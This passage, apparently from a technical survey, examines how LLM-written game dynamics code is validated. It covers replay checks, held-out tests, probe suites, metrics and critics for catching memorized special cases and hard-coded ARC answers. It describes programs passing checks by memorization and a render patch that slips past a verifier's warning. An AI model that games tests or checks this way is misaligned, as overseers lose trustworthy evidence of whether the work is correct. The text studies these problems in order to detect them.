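| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 84.4% |

Librarian nearly halved the description length and increased the share of tests passed by 6.33%. Codex used the same language model but compressed less and passed far fewer tests. It therefore seems to work much better to generate several candidates, discard those that break something and measure the rest than to ask an agent to simplify its code and accept the result. However, Librarian also grouped related programs before rewriting them, which may account for some of the difference.

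The agents did worse on whole software projects. Kovačič and colleagues list 17 refactorings of small and large collections, all of which increased the description length, to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. In two, errors stopped the new library from running. Some agents didn't follow their own plan or stopped early. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded some agents only for correct code, which would not encourage them to change a program that already passes its tests.

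These agents are from 2025, and newer ones can probably refactor much larger programs. Selecting the shortest rewrite that passes replay could still help with dynamics code, but Rodionov's script doesn't check the code and leaves the agent to decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.

There is also some evidence that shorter code transfers better to new problems. Kovačič and colleagues added the same kind of selection to REGAL, an earlier library-learning method, and tested the resulting libraries on problems that weren't used to build them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on simple drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on tasks about dates. But not every library function is general. In the contest experiments, 38% of Librarian's functions were used only once.

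Minimizing description length also reduced the number of tokens and the cyclomatic complexity, while minimizing either of those did not reliably reduce the other measures. Description length also agreed best with human preferences between pairs of refactorings, although the test used only 19 pairs and the four judges, who didn't know the scores, were authors of the paper.

### Deleting a true exception

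Too much simplification can remove a genuine exception. Suppose a single trapdoor, at (6, 2), sends the player back to the start. An agent told to assume simpler mechanics may delete the trapdoor's branch along with the branches for individual walls.

The replay check catches the mistake if the player has fallen through the trapdoor, because the simplified program predicts that the player stays at (6, 2). Rodionov's verification program replays every recorded attempt from level 1 onwards, so it still protects an exception from the first level when the agent is on the last. This works only if the agent runs the verification program and restores the branch when the check fails. The simplification agent in the ablation had no such program unless it wrote one.

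If the trapdoor isn't in the record, deleting it changes no replayed prediction. This situation is less odd than it sounds, because a language model can write a correct exception from prior knowledge without having seen it happen. In Block, for example, the gripper stays where it is when it tries to move past either end of the row. None of the 780 recorded steps shows this, yet most of Six and colleagues' first programs got it right. The record fits equally well with a gripper that wraps around to the other end:

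```python
column = min(column + 1, 2)   # stops at the right end
column = (column + 1) % 3     # wraps around
```

The second version applies the same rule to all three columns, but it is wrong. In three of the ten runs, the agent played its first episode with a correct program and then lost the edge rule during later refinement. Only one of the three had recovered it by the last episode. Two other runs had the wraparound from the start. Agents with a correct program solved 95% of their episodes, while those with the wraparound earned nothing.

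Six and colleagues don't establish why refinement replaced the correct rule, so the instruction to prefer short rules may not be the cause. The instruction to keep cases that already worked didn't prevent the replacement. New evidence didn't reliably correct the rule either, although agents with the wrong rule spent 38% of their actions on moves that changed nothing. Pinductor's scoring is less strict than an exact replay check. It scores programs by how closely they fit the observations, so a few contradictions can lower a program's score without ruling it out.

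A simplification pass can also merge two rules into one that covers too much. Suppose the code says that walls and red blocks stop the player, and the agent simplifies it:

```python
if cell in ("wall", "red block"): return state   # before
if cell != "floor": return state                 # after
```

Both versions pass replay if the player has only bumped into walls and red blocks. If the level contains a key that the player can pick up by walking onto it, the new version wrongly treats the key as an obstacle. The planner will then avoid the key, so the agent may never step onto it and produce a counterexample. The opposite mistake, treating an obstacle as open floor, shows up the first time the agent tries to walk through it.

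Six and colleagues found a similar merger in a game where stepping into lava ends the episode. In five of ten runs, the final program treated lava as something the player can't enter, like a wall. These runs earned an average reward of 0.457, compared with 0.514 for the five with correct programs. The agent had no reason to enter lava under either rule, so it made the same plans and the mistake barely affected its score.

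Some prompts encourage the model to add to its code rather than simplify it. Rodionov added one to a later version of the verification agent for when it keeps losing. If the agent loses after spending more than 50 further actions on a level, the script prompts it to consider what might be missing from the world model and propose a new hypothesis before the next attempt. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the score rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but the new version also had a faster game client, and Rodionov didn't test the two changes separately.

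## Testing on transitions the synthesizer has not seen

Rodionov's simplification prompts leave the agent to judge whether its new code is more general than the old. A held-out test partly settles this with data. The tester sets some transitions aside before synthesis starts, keeps them out of the prompts and the repair loop, and later compares the code's predictions with what happened. A lookup table built from the other transitions gets these right only by luck or when they repeat something in the record.

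A failed test shows that the code is wrong somewhere, but not why. On the 10 by 10 grid, the patch list with five branches gets 55 of the 400 state-action pairs wrong, and a program with no walls at all gets 60 wrong. Someone still has to read the code to find out whether it contains memorized special cases.

### How many test steps it takes

Those 55 wrong pairs give an error rate of 13.75%, which a test on pairs drawn uniformly at random exposes quickly. The chance that 20 draws all miss the errors is 0.8625^20, or about 5%.

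Steps from ordinary play are less likely to expose the errors, because a player who knows the level rarely walks into new walls. If only one step in 100 meets one of the 55 pairs, 100 independent test steps all pass with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Lowering that probability to 5% takes 300 steps, 15 times as many as the first test needs for the same program.

This is the miss probability (1 − r)^N from earlier, where r is the chance that one test step exposes an error. Since it is close to e^(−rN), a tester who accepts a 5% risk of missing the error needs about 3/r steps. For an error that shows up once in 1,000 steps, that is about 3,000 steps.

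Like the Occam bound, this calculation assumes that steps are independent, but the steps in a single run are not. For example, a long walk through an empty part of the level can produce 300 steps with no walls. Aguilar Martín's version of the calculation therefore counts whole games instead of steps.

### Which transitions to keep back

The simplest method is to hold out a random part of one run. This works well on the 16-step run from the grid example, in which every step is different and five are bumps. If four steps are held out at random, they include at least one bump 82% of the time, and code from a synthesizer that only patches the failures it is shown will have no branch for that bump.

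Holding out transitions at random works badly when play is repetitive. Suppose the player paces back and forth for 100 steps, covering the same ten state-action pairs ten times each. If the tester holds out 20 of these steps at random, each will almost certainly have an exact copy among the other 80, so a lookup table would score 100%. Removing duplicates helps, but an exact comparison won't match frames that differ only in a move counter.

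Holding out whole episodes stops neighbouring steps from landing on both sides of the split. However, episodes on one level usually start in the same state, and the same policy leads through many of the same cells. The test is still on-policy, meaning it covers states reached by the policy that produced the training data.

A tester who can save and restore the game can also return to a recorded state and try the other actions. Skoutnev and colleagues did this in their test of untried actions, where accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.1%. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test on four Atari games to compare its synthesized programs with PoE-World, the weighted collection of small programs described earlier. In the recorded states of the shooting game Assault, PoE-World predicted the player's position correctly for every action in the log, but for only 33% of all candidate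 actions. Mind-Studio's program scored 100% on both.

None of these tests can fail a patch list that has a branch for all 60 blocked moves, because it makes no mistakes on its own level. A new layout can. Suppose the next level also has ten interior walls, all in new places:

| Program | Wrong on the old level | Wrong on the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Patch list, 5 branches | 55 of 400 | 61 of 400 |
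| Patch list, 60 branches | 0 | 40 of 400 |
| Wall rule | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 40 errors come from the memorized branches, which stop the player at walls that no longer exist. The other half occur at new walls, for which the code has no branch.

In ARC-AGI-3, each new level tests the program on transitions the synthesizer has not seen, with no extra work. But new levels often introduce new mechanics that the program can't be expected to predict, so the clearest evidence of special-casing comes from failures that involve only objects and actions from earlier levels.

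To make a probe suite, the tester builds states that exercise every rule instead of taking them from play. For the grid, 12 probes would cover a free move, an interior wall and a border wall in each direction. The tester has to know the rules and have a source of correct answers, such as the game's own code. So researchers can use a probe suite to evaluate a synthesizer, but an agent in an unfamiliar game can't write one.

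### A memorizer with a perfect score

Schwoebel and colleagues measured how much the results of an on-policy test and a probe suite can differ, using their simulation of a software team. The simulation tracks a backlog, technical debt and bugs. One rule adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs.

One model in the comparison was a pure memorizer. It stored 10,000 transitions from random play and predicted each new step by looking up the most similar stored one. It reproduced all eight on-policy runs exactly but scored 30% on a probe suite that covered the special branches of the rules. On the same suite, a neural network trained on the same number of transitions scored 50%, and the synthesized program scored 100%.

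Random play in this simulation seems to return to a small set of states, since going from 100 to 1,000 transitions added almost no new distinct examples. The eight runs probably contained only transitions the memorizer had already stored.

The program's perfect score doesn't show that synthesizers avoid memorizing, because this synthesizer worked from written rules alone. Schwoebel and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which every method learned from the same 1,000 transitions:

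| Method | Learned from | Probe suite | Probes with values ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized program | Written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Synthesized program | Transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | Transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Memorizer | Transitions | 17% | 0% |

Without the written rules, the program did only slightly better than the neural network on ordinary probes. But it kept its score when the values became ten times as large, which a list of remembered values could not have done. Its errors therefore seem to come from wrong or missing rules. Schwoebel and colleagues report that the language model misread how debt affects bugs.

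They then tried other language models. A coding model with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions, more than the others, but only 33% of the probes. All of these models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the percentages are weak evidence about current synthesizers. The gap does show that code can score well on replay without capturing the rules.

### Rules left out and rules memorized

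Two studies by Aguilar Martín examine what passing a test on sampled play shows about a program. Both mainly concern missing rules, not memorized special cases.

The chess-like game with the hidden tiebreak shows how much a missing rule can lower a planner's score. The tiebreak rarely matters in random games, but it decides roughly half of the games between competent planners, because 43% of those games reach the 100-move limit. Aguilar Martín tested planners against an opponent that had the full rules. A planner that also had the full rules scored 49.5% over 2,400 games, counting draws as half a win. A planner with a hand-written copy of the game that lacked only the tiebreak scored 40.4%, although this copy was right about at least 98% of the states that came up. Nine synthesized programs that had passed the check without the tiebreak scored 34.5%.

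A test is more likely to find such an error if its games resemble the planner's. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon, in which players must work out hidden information, and deliberately gave the model a wrong function for doing so. The function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, but every game played with it ended in a loss. Replacing one of the random games with one guided by a planner produced four mismatches. But that planner used the true rules, so this remedy requires a correct copy of the game.

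In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied continuous motion. In one task, a wall blocks a cart travelling along a line towards a reward. The synthesizer received the equations of motion without the wall, plus 40 runs of random actions. The wall stood so far away that only 1.14% of random runs touched it.

Of 40 independent samples, 20 contained no contact with the wall. All 20 programs synthesized from those samples left out the wall and still passed the replay check, and the planner then drove the cart into the real wall in every episode. When the sample did contain a contact, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the general rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart task and a similar pendulum task.

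A few programs contained something closer to a special case. One stopped the cart only under the condition `abs(x2 - 4.0) <= 0.15 and abs(v2) <= 2.5`, which fits low-speed contacts near a wall at position 4. Special cases were more common with obstacles in two dimensions. When the prompt asked the model to think about regions, some programs covered the recorded contacts with clusters of tiny discs, treating them case by case. These programs failed the replay check on their own samples, so no held-out test was needed to reject them.

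Aguilar Martín then scored 1,034 saved programs on new runs. Of the 650 that had reproduced their own sample perfectly, 40 failed on a new sample of 40 runs. In 39 of these, every failure involved contact with the mechanism missing from the description. The remaining program included the pendulum's real stop but also a nonexistent second one on the other side.

Three more programs included a second stop that does not exist, and all three passed. They also passed another 100 runs, because the pendulum never swung into the region that stop affects. A dense grid of states, which works like a probe suite, exposed at least 131 errors in each of the four programs.

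Some errors can't be detected by tests of this kind but do no harm. In the two-dimensional tasks, an object that tries to enter an obstacle freezes where it was, so no run contains a state inside the obstacle. A program that is wrong only about such states will pass no matter how many runs it is tested on. The mistake never affects a decision because the planner can't reach those states either.

The second study also shows that holding data back for testing gives no extra protection against an omitted rule, if the synthesizer always leaves out rules that its sample doesn't show. With 40 runs for synthesis and 40 for testing, the omission goes unnoticed if none of the 80 runs shows the rule. For the cart, that probability is (1 − 0.0114)^80, or about 40%. The probability is the same if all 80 runs go into the replay check instead.

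Testing on held-out runs does protect against memorized special cases. If a run in the replay record reveals a wall, the synthesizer can add a branch for that contact and pass replay, but it can't do this for a wall that only a held-out run reveals. Neither study counts how many programs passed replay by memorizing. The 40 failures out of 650 mostly measure omissions, so they can't be used to estimate how common special cases are.

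### Held-out scores in published systems

Several well-known results don't include a held-out accuracy for the dynamics code. Dainese and colleagues, for example, report accuracy on the same transitions that guide the search for a program. With GPT-4 Turbo, their method reached 91% in environments with discrete actions. Their more independent measure is how well a planner does with the program. The programs averaged 0.81 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the real environment. Dainese and colleagues attribute the gap largely to end states, which are rare in the data, and partly to sparse coverage. Both explanations suggest that the programs are missing rules.

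The experiments on a separate set of programming-contest problems used a more cautious setup. The search scored each program on all the available tests, but the language model saw worked examples only from the first half. The model therefore couldn't copy the answers to the second half into its code, although the search still favoured programs that happened to pass those tests.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* warns that a function that estimates hidden information can pass every test built from recorded games and still make mistakes on new observations during play. Courtis and colleagues, who built OPINE-World, used held-out transitions to compare ways of structuring the code. The section on code review covers this comparison.

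In Mind-Studio, Dong and colleagues run each candidate program on a part of the record that the language model didn't see and keep the one that most often predicts the player's exact position. The score doesn't include other objects, so a program could misplace every enemy without lowering its score.

Dong and colleagues also tested the chosen programs on states from the session used for synthesis and on states from a separate session of random play. For comparison, they had a language model predict the outcomes directly, without writing a program. The figures are the shares of correct predictions for the actions in the log:

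| Game | Program, synthesis session | Program, new session | Direct prediction, synthesis session | Direct prediction, new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skiing | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Alien | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

On Alien, the program's score fell from 0.67 on the first session to 0.16 on the new one. Direct prediction fell by exactly as much, even though it had no code in which to store the first session, so the new session was probably harder for both methods. A drop between training and test data is evidence of memorization only if the two sets are equally difficult, or if a method that can't memorize does not show the same drop.

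### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out transition no longer tests generalization once the synthesizer uses it for repair. Suppose a tester draws 20 of the 400 grid pairs at random and the patch list fails on three. If the tester sends these failures back, the synthesizer can add three more branches, which raise the held-out score from 85% to 100% but lower the true error rate only from 13.75% to 13%.

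Aguilar Martín proves two bounds that show how much this matters. They concern functions that estimate hidden information, but the same argument works for dynamics code. If the program was final before the test and passes N independent games, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that a new game exposes an error is at most

ln(1/δ) / N.

If a program makes no errors on 300 test games and was written independently of them, we can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most 1% of games from the same distribution. If the program could depend on the test games, a version of the Occam bound applies instead, and the limit rises to 29% for a program of at most 120 bits. Real programs are far longer. At 10,000 bits, the bound stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until the test includes about 7,000 games.

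Using the test only to choose between finished programs does much less damage. If 20 candidates are final before the test, the numerator grows by ln 20, and the limit for 300 games goes from 1% to 2%. Mind-Studio's selection step works this way. Dong and colleagues found that sending failures back for another round of synthesis gave inconsistent gains, so they left that step out of their planning experiments. They also used held-out accuracy to choose the number of frames over which to predict. With four options the effect is probably small, but an unbiased estimate requires data not used for either choice.

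Drawing new games for every round of repair gives a faulty program several chances to pass by luck. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, each round used 120 new games, and repair stopped as soon as a program passed. A single batch had a 4.6% chance of containing no game decided by the tiebreak. With as many as seven batches in a run, the chance of drawing at least one such batch reached about 28%. Six of 20 runs with GPT-5.4 mini and three of 20 with GPT-5.4 ended this way, with a perfect score and no tiebreak in the code. Testing on one more batch after the first pass would have caught most of these programs, provided that those that failed were rejected instead of repaired again.

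CASSANDRA checks each edit against a second set of transitions, but this check has a milder version of the same weakness. Even if the synthesizer never sees the second set, some edits will improve the score on it by chance after enough attempts.

### Tests made from old transitions

A tester can also create new test cases by changing recorded ones. If moving everything one cell to the left makes no difference to the rules, then moving a recorded state and its outcome gives another correct transition without an extra action. For a change g, the test checks whether

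f(g(s), g(a)) = g(f(s, a)).

In one recorded step, the player pressed right at (4, 4) and a wall stopped the move. Moving the player and all the walls one cell to the left puts the player at (3, 4), still facing a wall. The wall rule again predicts no movement, but the patch list has no branch for (3, 4), so it wrongly predicts that the player moves through the wall.

The tester can also delete the wall from `state["walls"]` and leave the player at (4, 4). The wall rule then allows the move, but the patch list still blocks it because it never reads the wall map. Changing only the level number or the step count would expose branches that depend on those values.

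These tests give false alarms when the game lacks the symmetry they assume. In a game with gravity, turning the screen by 90 degrees changes what should happen. Moving a whole frame also moves a score display that ought to stay in the corner. An invisible trapdoor at (6, 2) doesn't move with the player and the walls, so the correct program would fail a test there.

Colours need particular care because dynamics code describes one fixed game. If red blocks stop the player and blue ones don't, swapping red and blue in the state should change the prediction. Schwoebel and colleagues rotated, reflected and recoloured tasks from ARC-AGI, an earlier set of grid puzzles, to produce more training examples. This was safe because they changed each task's examples and answers together, so the model could infer the new colours' roles from the examples.

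The pendulum in Aguilar Martín's study shows that testing for a false symmetry can favour the wrong program. The real pendulum has a stop on one side only, at an angle of 1.4. One program included that stop and an invented one at −1.4. A mirror test would have passed this program and failed the correct one. When a program fails a symmetry test, it is therefore safer to try the move in the real game than to use the altered transition to repair the program as if it had happened.

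Other tests need no recorded outcome. Schwoebel and colleagues run each program on a set of states and reject it if it breaks a declared invariant, a condition that must always hold. They report that each of their checks raised accuracy on the probe suite by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs unchecked. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* adds random play inside the model to check that the code doesn't crash. On the grid, random play with the invariant "the player stays on the board" would soon show that the patch list is wrong, because it lets the player walk off the edge at 38 of the 40 border moves, but this test wouldn't detect the missing interior walls.

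### What held-out data cost

Holding out transitions for testing is harder in ARC-AGI-3 than with a simulator that can produce more data, because every action counts against the agent's score. Twin's record for ft09 has only 74 distinct transitions. Holding out 15 would leave 59 for writing the code, and a program with a 10% error rate would still pass all 15 about 21% of the time, even if the steps were independent. RHAE squares efficiency, so an agent that would otherwise match the human baseline gets about 83% of the credit for a level if it uses 10% more actions to collect test steps.

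Cross-validation uses extra tokens instead of extra actions. The synthesizer writes five programs, each from a different four fifths of the recorded transitions, and the tester checks each program on the remaining fifth. The agent can then use all the data for its final program. The five scores show how well the synthesizer generalizes from this game's data, but cross-validation doesn't test the final program itself.

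Agents that compare each prediction with the next real frame, as Rodionov's does, already run a held-out test on every move, because the prediction comes before the synthesizer can see the outcome. A log of these first predictions therefore gives a held-out error rate without extra tests. Later repairs to the code shouldn't change the logged predictions.

The agent can learn more from a test step by choosing one for which plausible programs predict different outcomes. Schwoebel and colleagues simulated this with 108 possible versions of the software-team rules. Choosing the actions that best separated the remaining versions identified the true one after 11.2 transitions on average, compared with 14.7 for random actions. For two of the five rule sets they tested, random actions never identified the true version within the budget.

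By contrast, a log of planned moves covers only the actions the planner selected. It would miss the error in the earlier example, where a key is mistaken for an obstacle, because every prediction on the way around the key can be correct. A single action, walking into the key, would expose the error.

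## Reviewing the code for memorized states

A patch list with all 60 branches passes every prediction test on its own level, but anyone who opens the file can see that it lists cells. Code review can catch such special cases without using any actions in the game. The reviews that take the least effort only search the source text. Others compare the code with the recorded transitions, and those that take the most effort need a person or a language model to read the program.

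### Rules about what the code may contain

A program can memorize recorded transitions most easily by loading the file that contains them, so OPINE-World, the ARC-AGI-3 agent built by Courtis and colleagues, rejects any program whose source refers to that file. The program may store the opening state of each level, because the game chooses that state. The reward function may not read these stored states, because it could then recognize a success by looking up what came next.

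This check stops a program from opening the file but not from containing a copy of it. The grid's lookup table would pass, since its entries are ordinary Python literals.

OPINE-World also limits what a program may leave unpredicted. Some games draw a timer whose changes the program can't predict from the screen, so the synthesizer may propose a mask that excludes the timer from the replay check. The verifier accepts only an unbroken horizontal or vertical strip at most two cells wide, which on a 64×64 screen covers at most 128 cells, or about 3% of the frame. The strip can be anywhere on the screen, so a mask could still hide a narrow part of the playfield. Lehmann and colleagues control the same risk in Tycho by reporting how much of the frame the program predicted.

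Rodionov's verification agent has stricter written rules. Its prompt forbids loading real observations into the dynamics code, the function that sets up a level, or the function that draws the screen. But the setup function does receive the level's first frame, and in games that show only part of the map, it may also load a reconstructed map of the whole level. The prompt warns against treating unseen parts of that map as known. Twin's program for bp35 could have used such a map instead of its saved strips.

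A separate function, `apply_render_overrides`, handles visual details that the agent can't explain. It receives the level, attempt and step number, so it can patch one particular recorded frame, whereas the ordinary drawing function receives only the model's state. The verifier prints a warning whenever a patch changes a frame, and the prompt describes the patch as a sign that the model still lacks a mechanic, an object or a hidden variable. The agent can keep working with an incomplete model, and the warnings show a reviewer where to look for the gaps.

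A patch can still avoid the warning. The model's state must contain the level number and may contain a step counter, so the agent could put this line in the ordinary drawing function:

```python
if state["level"] == 2 and state["step"] == 12: frame[63][40] = 11
```

The harness does not enforce the loading ban either. Rodionov tested the ban and the patch function only as part of the whole verification agent, so their separate effects are unknown.

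### What complexity metrics miss

Standard software metrics also take little effort, because a program can compute them from the source code. Cyclomatic complexity starts at 1 for each function and rises by 1 for each decision, such as an `if` or a loop. Radon, the tool that Courtis and colleagues used, also counts each `and` and `or`. Nesting depth is the largest number of blocks inside one another. Courtis and colleagues measure how concentrated the decisions are by squaring each function's share of them and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if a single function contains every decision and 0.25 if the decisions are divided equally among four functions.

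Here are the metrics for the grid programs after the 16-step run, with nesting counted inside the function:

| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Nesting depth | Concentration | Wrong pairs out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | Undefined | 329 |
| Patch list with five branches | 11 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Patch list with exceptions in a set | 2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Wall rule | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

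The worst program, the table, has the lowest complexity because it contains no decisions. Moving the five exceptions into a set lowers the patch list's complexity from 11 to 2, the same as the wall rule's, but corrects none of its predictions. A rising complexity score can still be a useful warning if the synthesizer writes its exceptions as branches.

### Program structure and accuracy

Courtis and colleagues used these metrics to confirm that different instructions had produced differently organized programs. They then tested whether the organization affected accuracy.

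All the programs came from the same recording of 757 actions in the game g50t. The synthesizer, Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort, received the recording in batches of six actions and couldn't choose actions itself. There were five conditions, with five runs each. The full system could keep rules with the type of object they applied to or put interactions in shared code, guided by OPINE-World's statistics on what each action does to each type of object. One variant had to put all the dynamics in a single function, and another had to divide them by object type. Of the other two variants, one lacked the statistics and the other lacked the lasting notes in natural language.

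For the test, a random player produced 100,000 new trajectories. At each step, the program received the true state and had to predict every object record exactly.

| Condition | Exact predictions | Highest complexity of any function | Concentration | Source lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.9% ± 9.3 | 38 | 0.048 | 1,004 |
| Single function | 73.2% ± 16.5 | 257 | 0.476 | 915 |
| Divided by object type | 64.4% ± 23.6 | 49 | 0.056 | 1,107 |
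| No statistics | 71.6% ± 11.9 | 52 | 0.070 | 949 |
| No lasting notes | 66.9% ± 18.5 | 41 | 0.045 | 709 |

The full system had the highest average, but the runs varied a lot. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the full system's lead over each of the other conditions is less than twice the standard error of the difference.

The metrics were poor guides to accuracy. The single-function programs had by far the most complex functions and the second-highest accuracy. The programs written without lasting notes had the fewest lines and the least concentrated decisions, but ranked fourth in accuracy. Dividing the rules by object type produced the lowest accuracy, although it used the most output tokens. Courtis and colleagues explain that many effects in this game involve several objects at once and don't belong to any one type.

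The experiment doesn't show how many special cases each structure contained, and a random player may rarely reach the mechanics that matter later in a level. A broader review of the programs OPINE-World wrote found that most keep their transition logic in a central place and often organize updates by mechanic or by level. Courtis and colleagues don't report how many are organized by level, or whether those programs do worse on new levels.

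### What a change in the rules costs

A reviewer can also change the game and see how much code the synthesizer has to rewrite. If the grid's walls started to bounce the player back one cell, the synthesizer would only have to change what happens after the wall test in the wall rule, but it would have to edit every branch of the patch list.

Courtis and colleagues made two changes to the game g50t. One rotated a sliding door's direction of movement by 90 degrees relative to its orientation. The other made the timer count down every third move instead of every second. For each change and condition, the synthesizer repaired ten programs using 250 recorded actions from the altered game. They also measured the revisions needed when the original game introduced new mechanics on later levels.

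| Change | Structure | Lines changed | Share of code rewritten | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding doors | Full system | 4.8 | 0.75% | 25,600 |
| | Single function | 314.4 | 45.83% | 76,900 |
| | Divided by object type | 229.6 | 27.50% | 71,700 |
| New level | Full system | 107.5 | 25.92% | 101,500 |
| | Single function | 115.7 | 30.57% | 84,500 |
| | Divided by object type | 146.3 | 34.01% | 117,800 |
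| Timer | Full system | 100.3 | 15.75% | 39,800 |
| | Single function | 163.7 | 23.86% | 56,800 |
| | Divided by object type | 145.1 | 17.38% | 56,400 |

The difference is clearest for the doors. The full system changed fewer lines than each restricted structure in all ten matched pairs, which gives p = 0.00195, the lowest value possible with ten pairs. For the timer, the full system used significantly fewer tokens, but the differences in lines changed could be due to chance. New levels took about the same effort under all three structures, probably because a new mechanic often affects several objects.

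A small edit can still be a bad one, because it may only add a branch for one remembered state. Courtis and colleagues therefore also tested the repaired programs on new transitions from the game with the altered doors, and the full system's predictions had improved. A large rewrite doesn't prove memorization, because one long function can be hard to change even if it contains only general rules.

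### How much evidence a distinction needs

A reviewer can also check whether the record supports the conditions in the code. OPINE-World checks this for the distinctions it uses to explain why the same action has different effects.

When it generates candidates from an object's recorded fields, it leaves out position, raw pixels, collision flags and display information. Courtis and colleagues exclude them because they can split the data into individual instances. A candidate then has to meet three thresholds:

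- It must reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at least 0.05.
- At least one of the resulting subgroups must contain three or more samples.
- In that same subgroup, at least 95% of the samples must have the same outcome. With fewer than 20 samples, this means all of them.

Suppose the player has pressed right ten times, moving six times and bumping into a wall four times. To measure uncertainty, OPINE-World adds one imaginary observation of each outcome and computes the entropy, which with two outcomes ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. The adjusted proportions are 7/12 and 5/12, so the uncertainty is

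−(7/12 · log₂ 7/12 + 5/12 · log₂ 5/12) ≈ 0.980.

Splitting the presses by whether there is a wall on the right gives a group of six moves, with an uncertainty of 0.544, and a group of four bumps, with an uncertainty of 0.650. The weighted average is 0.586, a reduction of 0.394. The table compares this split with a split by the player's cell, assuming the six moves started in six different cells.

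| Distinction | Where the bumps happened | Reduction in uncertainty | Largest subgroup with one outcome | Meets the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the right | Any cells | 0.394 | 6 presses | Yes |
| Player's cell | Four different cells | 0.062 | 1 press | No |
| Player's cell | Three at (4, 4), one at (4, 5) | 0.120 | 3 presses | Yes |

In the second row, the reduction is large enough, but no cell has three samples. In the third, the player pressed right at the same wall three times, which is enough to meet all three thresholds. The thresholds can't exclude a distinction based on position in this case, so the list of excluded fields has to do it.

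The synthesizer can also propose its own distinctions as Python functions, with slightly different thresholds. Each value that a function returns must have at least two samples, and at least 90% of them must have the same outcome. OPINE-World accepts at most 16 such functions, each with at most 12 observed values, so a function that returned the player's cell would soon exceed the 12-value limit. In the third row's data, a function that returned true only at (4, 4) would also fail, because one of the seven other presses would still be a bump. But a function that returned true at both (4, 4) and (4, 5) would separate the bumps perfectly and meet the published thresholds, even though it would only be a memorized list of cells written as a general property.

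The thresholds determine which distinctions guide exploration and which ones OPINE-World recommends to the synthesizer, but they don't restrict the dynamics code. The synthesizer still receives the full recorded states and can write a condition on any part of them. Courtis and colleagues didn't test other threshold values, and their experiment without the statistics removed the whole mechanism.

### Filters for hard-coded answers

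Research on the original ARC puzzles has dealt with a similar problem. Each puzzle has two to ten example pairs of input and output grids. A program must turn every example input into its output and then solve a new input, but it can pass the examples by storing their outputs.

*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from the newsletter Trelis, reports that about 5–20% of the programs in one project were trivial and hard-coded output values. The worst mapped particular input grids to particular outputs. Such programs could score 100% on the examples but usually failed on the new input.

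The project built on SOAR, a system that Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, trained on its own attempts at writing programs. According to Trelis, SOAR tries to remove programs that directly contain an output grid, but a simple text filter misses programs that store the output in pieces. For example, if the correct output is a small plus sign, a search for the complete grid would not find it here:

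```python
def transform(grid):
    top = [[0, 3, 0], [3, 3, 3]]
    bottom = [[0, 3, 0]]
    return top + bottom
```

The project's two researchers briefly tried to detect hard-coded programs with language models and embedding models, which represent text as numbers so that software can compare it, but neither helped. One of the researchers then built a small classifier based on features of the code. Trelis describes its precision and recall as reasonable but gives no figures. The researchers used the classifier to remove hard-coded programs from their training data. When programs voted on an answer, the researchers gave hard-coded ones less weight rather than excluding them, because they were occasionally right.

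Under SOAR's voting formula, even one memorizing program can outscore many others. A proposed output gets one point for each program that produces it, plus 1,000 times those programs' average accuracy on the examples. If 40 programs each solve two of three examples and agree on an output, that output gets about 40 + 667 = 707 points. A single program that stored all three examples and guesses at the new input gets 1 + 1,000 = 1,001. Pourcel and colleagues submit the two outputs with the most points, so the better answer could still be submitted, but two memorizing programs with different outputs could displace it.

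When two programs had the same accuracy on the examples, SOAR preferred the shorter one for its training data, because training on long programs made the model slower at writing new ones.

The 5–20% range doesn't apply to dynamics code. An ARC program returns a whole grid, so a stored answer is a recognizable block of data. In dynamics code, a special case may change only one coordinate, and legitimate code often contains stored shapes and colours.

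### Human and automated reviewers

When simple filters aren't enough, someone has to read the code. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) combines automated counts with reading to study an agent that writes short programs while it plays ARC-AGI-3. The researchers counted code patterns in all 9,170 distinct programs from 100 published plays and found, for example, that the model rotated cells in its own code more often than it used a ready-made shape description that stays the same under rotation. But the counts couldn't show whether that description was unsuitable or just unnecessary.

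The researchers read the code from forty stretches of play, each on a single level that another play had completed. In thirteen, the code contained an incorrect measurement, search or simulator. Because the researchers selected the stretches, this isn't an error rate for all the programs. The category also covers much more than memorized states. The researchers caution that a diagnosis doesn't show that the suggested fix would work.

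OPINE-World automates this kind of reading with a separate critic. On some synthesis rounds, apparently every third, the critic reviews code that already passes the replay check. It looks for constants tied to one layout, interactions that the code leaves out and generalizations that the evidence doesn't support. If the record confirms a problem, the synthesizer repairs the code and runs the replay check again. Otherwise, the agent keeps the suspected problem as an open hypothesis and gets a suggested experiment. This review is stricter than that of DreamTeam's Critic, which tests for overfitting by checking whether a patch breaks earlier steps.

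The experiments help because a reader often can't tell a memorized special case from a real exception by reading the code. If the code has a branch for a single wall at (4, 4), the critic could suggest trying to move right into another wall. Being blocked again would support a general wall rule, while a successful move would suggest that the first obstacle was different.

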